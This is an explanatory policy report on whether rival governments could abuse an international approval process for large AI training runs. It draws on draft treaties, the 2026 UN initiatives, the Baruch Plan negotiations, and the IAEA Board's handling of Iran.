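# Fear that rivals would weaponize an international AI approval process

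## What an international approval process for AI training would do

An international approval process for artificial intelligence (AI) would require developers to get an international body's permission before starting or continuing a very large training run. No such body exists as of December 2026. Researchers have drafted versions of the process because they expect that some future AI systems could do serious harm far outside the country that built them. Any state that joined would give other states, including rivals, a say over its most advanced AI projects, and a government may stay out for that reason alone. In this report, politicization means deciding a technical question according to alliances or interests, and weaponization means using a body's powers to hurt a rival, whatever the merits of the case.

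### Training runs and computing power

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty counts as training both the first long run on large datasets and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time.

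Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about the output of the largest nuclear power plants.

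Governments care about the finished model's abilities, which a limit on computation regulates only indirectly. Scher and colleagues concede this and would have preferred to limit capability, but they settled for computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate a run's computation in advance, and outsiders can check it, since a frontier run needs thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Those chips also come from few suppliers. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters. Only a few companies carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each, so a regulator could plausibly examine every run.

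The proxy becomes less accurate over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability after two years with a ninth of the operations, and dangerous models that would once have exceeded the limit would fall below it. Somebody must therefore have the power to lower the limit, and that power is also useful to a rival, as the imagined case below shows.

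### Approval and weaker kinds of oversight

Public discussion often conflates four things an international body might do. Under notification, a developer tells the body that it plans a training run. Under standard-setting, the body writes common rules, for instance on how to test models or protect them from theft. Under inspection, its staff check whether developers and states follow those rules. Under prior approval, a developer cannot start a run until the body agrees. Only prior approval lets other states stop a run simply by withholding their consent.

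This difference matters when people call for "an IAEA for AI", as politicians and company heads have since 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the agency cannot itself punish a state that breaks the rules. It gathers evidence and can report to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, where enforcement depends on the major powers. A faithful copy of the IAEA for AI would therefore inspect and report while a country's training runs went ahead.

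Rivals can abuse inspection too. An inspector may take secrets home, and a hostile report may help justify sanctions. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. But a state that wants to use an inspection report against a rival still has to persuade others before the rival's programme suffers. Under prior approval, the programme is on hold until the body acts, so any vacancy, quarrel or missed meeting that delays the decision helps an obstructive member.

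One of the four activities can also lead to another. In Belfield's sketch of national regulation, companies at first only notify their government of a planned training run. Later the regulator requires a risk assessment beforehand, and eventually it may require approval for particular runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

### One application from start to finish

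In a hypothetical case, a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its home state and that state's main rival both belong to an international approval body. A board of member states makes the body's decisions, and a secretariat of permanent staff gathers and assesses evidence. No company has ever applied to such a body, so the dangers at each step are inferences. The MIRI draft helps to make them concrete because it describes the institutions and procedures in more detail than most proposals do. Its board is an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, and its secretariat is a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General.

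Whether the company needs permission depends first on how much computation its training run would use. Belfield takes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. At that threshold, the imagined run would need permission, but a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not. A rival with influence over the threshold could push for a number, or a way of counting computation, that covers this company's next project but not the rival's. The MIRI draft lets the Director-General change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The draft also has a list of permitted training techniques, so a developer with a new method could stay well within the computation limit and still be barred from using it until it was added to the list.

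Next the company submits its file. Belfield suggests a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For a training run, it would cover expected capabilities, information security and plans for testing. Scher and colleagues go much further and require all training code and data, under supervised and logged access. Such a file would be very useful to a competitor, and the obvious abuse is a leak. The MIRI draft protects against this by barring inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the site and requiring the secretariat to guard commercial and state secrets. But it also requires the secretariat to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Indian developer's file would therefore routinely go to the two strongest competitors.

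The secretariat then assesses the file. A rival can do harm at this stage without casting a vote, because staff can keep asking for more documents. Article IV of the MIRI draft, which governs training, allows requests for any additional documentation and sets no deadline for an answer, although elsewhere the draft gives a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month delay would use up most of the American lead if Chinese training continued meanwhile.

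Members can also weaken the secretariat. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, may recall him or her, and adopts the budget. It acts by consensus, so a decision fails if any member formally objects. Either government could leave the post empty by objecting to every candidate, or delay funding for assessors.

After the assessment, a hostile member may vote to refuse the application. It may also place a hold, which suspends the application without rejecting it, and so avoid having to defend a refusal in public. How much one member can achieve depends on whether the rules treat an unanswered application as granted or as blocked, and on how many votes a decision takes. Under any rules, bad faith will be hard to prove, especially where the science is unsettled. The board is judging a model that does not exist yet, on evidence that experts consider weak, and a member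 that wants to hurt a rival may give the same arguments as one that is honestly cautious.

Approval with conditions can be nearly as damaging as refusal. The board might demand a smaller run, costly security measures or foreign observers on site. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from either government may require modifications before they sign. During training, the secretariat may request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and may order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Each of these powers has a good safety rationale, since dangerous abilities may appear only midway through a run. But a competitor's government would also have a motive to seek a pause, because it would leave an expensive data centre idle, and a term as vague as "worrisome" could be used to justify one.

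If the company's home state objects to a blocked application, it needs a body to appeal to. An appeal does little good if the members who blocked the application also rule on the appeal, or if the appeal panel's seats are vacant. Article XI of the MIRI draft sends disputes about how the parties apply the agreement to the Executive Council. The Council acts by consensus, so a member that withheld approval for bad reasons could also block a finding against itself.

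The last step is enforcement, which matters if the company trains its model without permission. International bodies rarely have force of their own. Wasil describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies compliance with the ban on those weapons, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but the Security Council blocked stricter measures after Russia pledged to support Syria. A state with powerful allies may therefore be able to ignore a refusal to approve training that a weaker state would have to accept.

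Scher and colleagues try to close that gap with measures that escalate from trade sanctions and visa bans to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Under their draft, a single party may act if it has credible evidence of a prohibited project. The draft also presumes that unauthorized development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A government could therefore withhold its signature for selfish reasons and later cite the unapproved run as grounds for an attack. To guard against pretexts, the draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, rules out annexation and regime change, and requires a public statement of reasons. But the review afterwards again falls to the Executive Council.

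### Where the proposals place the power to refuse

The MIRI draft gives that power directly to the American and Chinese governments. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, whether in Brazil or California, needs written approval from on-site inspectors from both countries, and either side may withhold it. The draft normally bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outright. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the imagined company's run would exceed the limit many times over. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

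Case-by-case approval therefore applies to medium-sized runs. Rivals' leverage over frontier runs comes from their say over exemptions and the ban itself. The secretariat may exempt activities such as medical technology or safety evaluations, including some above the ban's threshold, but any Executive Council member can veto an exemption. Permanent changes to the ban require the Council's approval.

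Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power on the grounds that the two countries are the centres of frontier development, neither would trust anybody else's checking, and a small board can act quickly. Mutual dependence may also give each country some protection, since either government would expect its own applications to be refused if it refused the other's out of spite. That restraint is weaker when the applicant is a third country, which cannot withhold approval in return. The Council can admit further members, but only if its existing members agree.

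In Belfield's design, national regulators would approve or refuse individual training runs, and an International AI Agency above them would set standards, monitor compliance, perhaps inspect data centres, and promote access to AI's benefits. States would have a reason to obey because members of a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states found not to comply with the agency's safeguards. Stockpiling would not protect a country for long, because new chips make old ones obsolete within months or years.

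Formally, no foreign government would vote on the imagined company's file. But an adverse finding would threaten a whole country's hardware supply, so a rival that could influence the finding would have a stronger weapon than the refusal of one run. The lack of a voting rule, appointment procedure or route of appeal in Belfield's description of the agency is therefore a serious omission. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely than a universal one. The United States would then have little to fear from Chinese votes, but China would see its rivals deciding who may buy chips. Belfield replies that export controls already deny China such chips and that his scheme would at least offer a way to regain access. He does expect resentment, possibly from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

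Two earlier proposals date from 2023. In one, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. According to Belfield's summary, it was modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which monitor how states regulate an activity and leave the states to oversee individual firms. The organisation would withhold approval by denying a country its certificate. It would make such decisions less often than a body that approved single training runs, but each would affect every developer in the country. Belfield's summary does not cover voting, appointments or appeal.

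The other, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such a cap treats everyone alike day to day, and nobody has to rule on individual applications below it. Disputes would arise instead when someone wants to raise the cap.

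Finke examined a range of arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, he considers a council of safety experts that would have to approve any rise in the cap. States might well disagree with such a council about which risks matter most or how much caution is right. He argues that they would see its judgement as a limit on their sovereignty and become less likely to join. He also warns that somebody may spend resources on keeping restrictions in place after safe development has become possible, which is a version of the fear of weaponization. He recommends a fixed period of restriction during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. He would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and suggests four months' notice.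 A state could use that right to escape an abusive process, but also to leave because it disliked an honest refusal.

### The United Nations initiatives of 2026

Governments have so far discussed something much looser than an approval process. On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The list therefore lacks most of the countries that would be most likely to apply to an approval body or be rivals on its board.

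Under the Call, companies would adopt transparent safety protocols, independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its most far-reaching passage invites UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The Call is not binding, and as Hindustan Times notes, it neither creates an agency nor names the thresholds. Some press coverage makes it sound stronger. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), for example, has the leaders urging binding safety measures, which may be a fair account of their aim.

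None of these measures requires approval before training. Testing before deployment happens after the model has been trained, when its developer may already be using it internally. A duty to convene requires states to meet and talk, but the reported wording gives them no power to stop anything.

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went a little further on institutions. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he asked states to consider a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets out principles and leaves details to later agreements. He also raised the idea of a body to set common technical standards, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA as examples. He called for rigorous testing before deployment and for ways to intervene when autonomous systems misbehave. He was also more explicit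 about what he thought impossible, saying it was "too late to call for a halt" given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Those are among the pressures that would make a permission system hard to establish.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Call. In September he asked for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). By 24 November he was asking for a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks to be set up within twelve months, with international oversight to keep humanity in control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Oversight could include a power to refuse, but neither report mentions one. The leading powers' reactions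 were already mixed in September, when the United States opposed a global regulatory body and China called for stronger regulatory frameworks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

A wary government may still expect an approval process to follow. The Call includes thresholds and verification, which any permission system would need, and Belfield's path for national regulation moves in small steps from simple notification to prior approval. A state that expects the same progression at the UN has a reason to resist standards and verification, before any rival has power over its training runs.

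## What governments have said about rivals on an oversight body

Governments argued about rivals on a licensing body long before anyone proposed one for AI. In March 1947 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate to the United Nations, told the Security Council that a planned atomic authority would have a majority unfriendly to his country, and that the Soviet Union could not leave its economy to that majority. American and Chinese officials have recently expressed wariness about international oversight of AI, but they mostly give other reasons.

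### The Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), which the American delegate presented on 14 June, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with far more power than today's IAEA. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, including any plant that produced fissionable material in dangerous quantities. It would also control the world's uranium and thorium and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries would need its licence to run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generate power.

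Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless activities was "not hard and fast" and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. Anyone with influence over the Authority could therefore have changed what a rival was allowed to do on its own. A rival could use a movable computation threshold for AI in the same way.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each had a veto. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy, saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted punishment to be fast because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate would use up that time.

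Baruch's list of offences included running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms. If the Authority refused a licence and a great power went ahead anyway, that power would have committed an international crime and could not have vetoed the penalty. This made the Authority's ordinary decisions much more threatening. But Baruch did not explain how the Authority would vote on those decisions, and he discussed the veto only in relation to punishment. Mexico wanted to go further. The United Nations (1946) record of the Commission's work lists a Mexican amendment among the points still open. It would have barred any government from obstructing control or inspection by veto "or otherwise".

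The order of events also favoured the United States. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the control system was working, and it would release its technical knowledge in stages. So other countries would have opened their mines and plants to the Authority while the United States still had its bombs.

### Gromyko's reply

Gromyko answered within a week. A diplomatic telegram by Smith (1946) summarizes his counter-proposal, an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, all of which were American. He also insisted that "the veto should be retained in any circumstances," according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. At this stage he defended the veto as a principle of the UN, and the report includes no explanation from him of whose votes he feared.

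In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), Shils, an American sociologist who followed the talks, suggested that the plan alarmed Moscow because it would bring large numbers of foreign inspectors and factory managers onto Soviet soil and remove the veto. He wrote that the veto had reassured the Soviet Union against the "usually hostile majority" in the Security Council.

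Gromyko (1947) made the same point himself on 5 March 1947, when he discussed the Commission's report in *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council*. As quoted in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947), he said the control body would have a majority that might take one-sided decisions, "a majority on whose benevolent attitude" the Soviet Union could not count. He said his country, and probably others, therefore could not hand over the "fate of its national economy" to such a body.

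Gromyko's objection is close to the fear of a weaponized AI approval process. He assumed that members would vote with their allies and that their votes would settle economic questions, such as who could run which plants. An unfriendly majority could do plenty of damage through its normal powers, so he did not need to claim that anyone would invent a Soviet violation.

But Gromyko's speech also raised objections that were unrelated to how anyone would vote and that even a perfectly impartial authority would not have satisfied. He complained that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, and he opposed giving inspectors unlimited access. He accused the United States of trying to monopolize atomic energy. He also insisted that existing bombs be destroyed before any treaty was signed, which would have removed the American advantage.

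### The American answer and the end of the talks

The United States tried once to soften its position on the veto. In late 1946 Baruch suggested dividing violations into two groups. Governments would unanimously define some offences in advance, and nobody could veto punishment for those. The rest would stay with the Security Council and its usual veto. This would have protected the Soviet Union against a majority that invented new offences, but not against one that refused licences or placed plants elsewhere.

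Several friendly delegations thought the quarrel over the veto was unnecessary. General McNaughton of Canada argued that abolishing the veto would gain very little in practice, because punishing a great power by force meant war whether it resisted with arms or with a veto. Britain's Sir Alexander Cadogan had hoped that different wording might win everybody's agreement. China's delegate, Quo, told the Commission that he would vote for Baruch's resolutions if it came to a vote, though a unanimous decision might be better. Shils presents Quo's remark as typical of many delegates who ended up supporting the American position. The willingness of governments to vote with Washington despite their doubts also helps to explain the Soviet worry.

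The Soviet Union abstained when the Commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, on the grounds that it did not prohibit the bomb. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's information office, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, with only token debate afterwards. The negotiators kept talking until spring 1948, and the plan's supporters then took it to the Security Council.

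*The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, a U.S. State Department telegram of June 1948, sets out American preparations for that debate. The Department wanted the Council to finish before July, because Ukraine, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, would hold the chair that month and the Soviet Union would follow in August. It planned to consult as many governments as possible except the Soviet Union and its satellites. If Moscow vetoed the main resolution, an ally would propose sending the reports to the General Assembly, and the American delegate would argue that the veto did not apply because this was a procedural matter. In another 1948 paper, the Department predicted that "the great majority of the other nations will vote approval". The two documents show that American officials counted votes by alliance and wanted to keep the chair out of Soviet hands, and Gromyko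 was right to expect the same on a control board. These are normal diplomatic tactics, however, and they do not show that Washington meant to use an atomic authority to strangle Soviet industry.

Philip Jessup opened the debate for the United States on 11 June. He argued that the Soviet Union had rejected the plan as an infringement of its national sovereignty and had not claimed it would be ineffective. This fairly described part of Gromyko's case. But Jessup's summary, as the State Department's editors give it, omits Gromyko's concern about a hostile majority, which was the part that different voting rules might have addressed.

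On 22 June nine members of the Council voted for the American resolution, but the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it, and the Soviet vote counted as a veto. The Council then agreed by nine votes to none to send the reports to the General Assembly. President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion in September 1949. By the following month, the official account attributed the failure only to disagreement over sovereignty. According to a chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human-rights group, a committee of six powers reported that the majority put world security above sovereignty while the Soviet Union put its sovereignty first.

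The comparison with AI is imperfect. Baruch's Authority would have owned factories and mines, while most AI proposals would leave data centres with their current owners. The Soviet Union, which objected in 1947, was also behind in nuclear technology and had few allies, whereas the United States, the most outspoken opponent of global AI oversight in 2026, leads in AI.

### Telling the objections apart

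The committee of six made a mistake that is easy to repeat with AI. A government that rejects international oversight may object to any foreign authority over its affairs, dislike the rules themselves, want to keep its lead over competitors, or fear that rivals would misuse the oversight body. Officials often give several of these reasons in one speech.

One way to separate these objections is to ask whether the government would still object if the body's members and staff were completely impartial. A government that feared only weaponization would have no reason to. One that cares about sovereignty would still object, because the decision would still be made abroad. So would one that dislikes regulation, which would presumably oppose the same rules at home. A leading state might object even more strongly, since an impartial body could honestly decide that the most advanced models needed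 the longest review.

Designers of an approval process need to know which objection they face. Deadlines, voting rules and appeals can make it harder for rivals to misuse an oversight body, but they do little to satisfy a government that rejects any foreign authority. Lighter rules might win over opponents of regulation, but a hostile board could still apply them unfairly.

### American statements since 2025

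The Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The heading suggests a complaint close to Gromyko's. In the passage, the administration says that too many efforts by the UN, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies have advocated burdensome regulation, promoted vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas at odds with American values, or been targets of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

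Only the last complaint concerns a rival's influence inside an international body, and it is about companies writing technical standards to suit themselves, which is politicization at most in the terms used here. The strategy does not mention China voting down, delaying or attaching conditions to an American project. Its remedy is for American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence. This also suggests moderate alarm, since a government that thought its rivals were about to gain control of its AI industry would probably want stronger protection than advocacy. The strategy's section on export controls recommends new agreements among smaller groups of countries to avoid "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies", but it does not mention hostile votes as a reason.

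American officials became much blunter in September 2026. On the 22nd, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the line at the Security Council. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes him as saying that "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". He added that Americans' own representatives would legislate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their people. Kratsios combined this sovereignty argument with a dislike of regulation, describing American policy as "permissionless innovation", but he also mentioned that the government had worked with frontier laboratories on testing.

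Kratsios also accepted international dialogue on AI but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*. That warning could apply even to the non-binding Call for Control. In the reported remarks, he does not say who would sit on a regulator or how it would vote.

Trump spoke mainly about winning. He told the General Assembly that whoever won superintelligence would win overall, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Later that week, after talks with Xi Jinping in Washington had produced little on AI beyond a hotline for high-risk incidents, he explained why he did not want closer cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is the plainest statement of the lead objection by any of these officials. The phrase "open it up" may also reflect a worry that the Chinese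 would learn secrets, and an approval process that required developers to hand over code and data would add to that worry. Trump did not mention the separate danger that a rival could block an application.

When the two leaders met again in November, in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). As reported, Trump again objected to regulation in general and did not mention China's influence over the regulator.

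A leading country has particular reason to fear a hostile board, since any delay shrinks its lead. If the United States is as far ahead as Trump claims, China would have a motive to obstruct American training runs, given the chance. Trump did not draw that conclusion in these remarks, though an analyst reasonably could.

### Chinese statements

China views the UN more favorably. At the same Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" for AI to be set up soon, with institutions that would help preserve peace and security. China did not endorse the Call for Control, but The Irish Times describes the country as open to international oversight within the UN.

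If Fu meant consensus in the strict sense, neither China nor the United States could ever be outvoted. He may have meant only broad agreement, since diplomats also use the word that way. Either way, he was proposing a general framework, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests that China would let a UN body approve or refuse its training runs.

Fu sounded more like Gromyko when he attacked Pax Silica, Washington's initiative to reduce Western reliance on Chinese suppliers in AI and chipmaking. He said forming exclusive circles that force countries to pick sides "politicises and instrumentalises" science and technology and helps a few major powers monopolize technological advantages. Gromyko had made the same charge of monopoly, and "instrumentalizing" technology is close to what this report calls weaponization.

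Fu, however, was objecting to a group that China is not in, whereas Gromyko feared belonging to a body in which his country would always lose the vote. Fu's complaint would apply more directly to the agency of American allies that Belfield expects, and Beijing would have good grounds to be suspicious of that agency. The strategy reproduced by AGORA treats denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security. Chinese officials could cite that language to explain why they did not want an American on a board that approved Chinese training runs.

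China may also prefer the UN because it is confident of support there. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Beijing has gained diplomatic ground in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods. They cite a series of Chinese initiatives, from the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 to an action plan in 2025. If they are right, China might do well in a vote of the whole UN membership, where the United States could rely on a majority in 1948.

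### From standards to blocked training runs

No American or Chinese official says in the statements above that a rival would use an international body to block a training run. That fear is an inference from the powers in the draft treaties, the officials' evident distrust of each other, and the Soviet precedent, though officials may well hold it in private.

Officials may be silent simply because no government has proposed an AI approval process, so they have had no voting rule to object to. Gromyko, by contrast, was responding to a detailed plan and could work out who would hold the majority on its control body. Kratsios could reject the idea of a "global regulator" without discussing its board.

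Even analysts who worry about Chinese influence tend to describe a slower kind of harm. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of China's approach to help Chinese exporters and to bring "increasing costs, friction, and political dilemmas for American AI firms". They expect this to happen through rule-writing. Chinese rules already cover which data developers may train models on, what the models may produce, and which reviews developers must complete before offering a service. A think tank under China's industry ministry has published a safety benchmark with a category for "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues.

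Their argument is mainly about markets, but it can be extended to an approval process. If an international body adopted safety tests with categories like these, an American developer might fail because its model discussed Taiwan freely. No member would need to cast a hostile vote, because the harm would have been done years earlier, when the members agreed on the tests. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help write international rules for this reason, and they criticize Washington's habit of rejecting any international intervention as "a restriction on its sovereignty".

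### Sincere fear or pretext

A sceptic may suspect that governments talk about hostile rivals to hide a wish to keep racing. Distrust of an opponent is easier to defend in public than that wish, and a government that wants no limits can always say that the other side would abuse them.

Shils describes two years of exasperation in which most of the Soviet Union's negotiating partners became increasingly convinced that Moscow did not want effective control at all. Soviet proposals of June 1947 allowed inspection, but inspectors would normally visit only the plants that a government had declared. When other delegates asked whether inspectors could search for secret plants, Gromyko put off answering. The Soviet archives partly support the sceptics. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says in a note on its collection of these papers that Stalin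 and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

The Soviet Union was rushing to build its own bomb while it negotiated. This does not necessarily show that its fear of a hostile majority was insincere, because a country that really had that fear would also have wanted a bomb. The United States, which also said it wanted international control, kept expanding its arsenal during the same period, according to OSTI.

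A better test is whether the objector can name the powers it fears, propose a change, and accept the rest of the scheme once it gets that change. Gromyko did some of this. In December 1946 he agreed that control and inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases", further than he had gone before. In February 1947 he submitted twelve amendments, one of which accepted international management of existing plants. Two weeks later he called such management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". In August he showed some interest in quotas that would divide atomic activities among regions. Quotas written into a treaty might have partly eased his fear, since a hostile majority could not then have moved all the plants elsewhere. But by September he had left quotas off his list of acceptable controls and ruled out licensing altogether.

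Either a deceiver or a delegate with poor instructions might behave like this. Shils leaned towards the second explanation. He thought the Soviet government had not studied the American plan properly and was making up its mind as it went along. He also criticized the other side for ignoring Gromyko's request in August 1947 to discuss the points on which they agreed. He wrote that the discussion would probably have led nowhere, but that the Commission should have held it anyway. Because it did not, nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a scheme with firm limits on the majority's powers.

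Another test of a government's sincerity is whether it supports the same protection for its opponents. A state that really fears biased majorities should want safeguards against them even in bodies where its allies hold the majority. The United States would have done badly on this test in 1948, since it relied on a large majority and looked for ways around the Soviet veto.

China has called for decisions by consensus, a remedy one would expect from a country that feared being outvoted. But a strict consensus rule would also let China block any finding against itself, however well founded, just as the veto would have let the Soviet Union do. China could show good faith by accepting a narrower rule, such as one that protected it on appointments and deadlines but gave it no power to stop an adverse safety finding.

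The United States has not yet cited what its rivals would do as a reason for its refusal. If its officials begin to make that argument, negotiators could test it by offering specific protections and seeing whether the American position changes. Given its reasons so far, the position probably would not change, because Kratsios rejected a global regulator of any design and Trump does not want to share a lead.

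## Votes on Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency

Iran says its rivals have already weaponized an international agency against it. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's Board of Governors reported the country to the UN Security Council. Days later, Press TV's *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026), a commentary from Iranian state television, accused Western powers of using nuclear oversight to pressure Tehran. Outsiders can check this charge more easily than most similar ones because the Board has ruled on Iran repeatedly since 2003, has made its main resolutions public, and has also dealt with countries friendly to the United States that broke similar rules.

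### The Board and its majority

The Board has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members, mostly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms under regional quotas. In practice the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France always have seats, while elected members like Niger leave when their terms end.

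Members have found this balance hard to change. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) titled the 1979–81 chapter of its history of the Board's composition "Consultations Without End". The General Conference approved eight more seats in 1999, but according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, the change cannot take effect until two-thirds of all member states accept it.

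Under the IAEA's Statute, each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, but most other decisions need only a simple majority of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so a resolution could pass with support from fewer than half the members. The Board can also decide, by simple majority, to require a two-thirds majority for other kinds of question.

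The Board also controls the staff who supply its evidence. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* place the Director General, who heads the secretariat, under the Board's authority. Iran can speak at the meetings where the Board discusses its case, but it was not a member of the Board and had no vote in the recent decisions.

### From an inspector's sample to the Security Council

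States that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring the material and swabbing surfaces for stray particles. If inspectors find processed uranium at a place the state never declared, the secretariat asks for an explanation. The Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, then reports the answers to the Board. The work up to this point is mostly technical.

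The Board has to decide what the facts mean. In November 2024 it asked Grossi for a full assessment of the open questions about Iran. He delivered the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) on 31 May 2025. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places. He could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stock, or was still hiding it from inspectors.

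Twelve days later, the Board adopted the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons, and that the matter raised questions within the Security Council's competence.

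Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council. But the resolution let the Board decide the timing and content of that report later, and the Board took almost fifteen months. Western officials discussed a referral before the Board's meeting in June 2026 but left it out of their draft, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. In the text that passed, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board said only that it stood ready to act. No discovery by inspectors determined the eventual date. The sponsors could hold back the referral while the United States and Iran negotiated, and politics can most easily influence the process through this discretion over timing.

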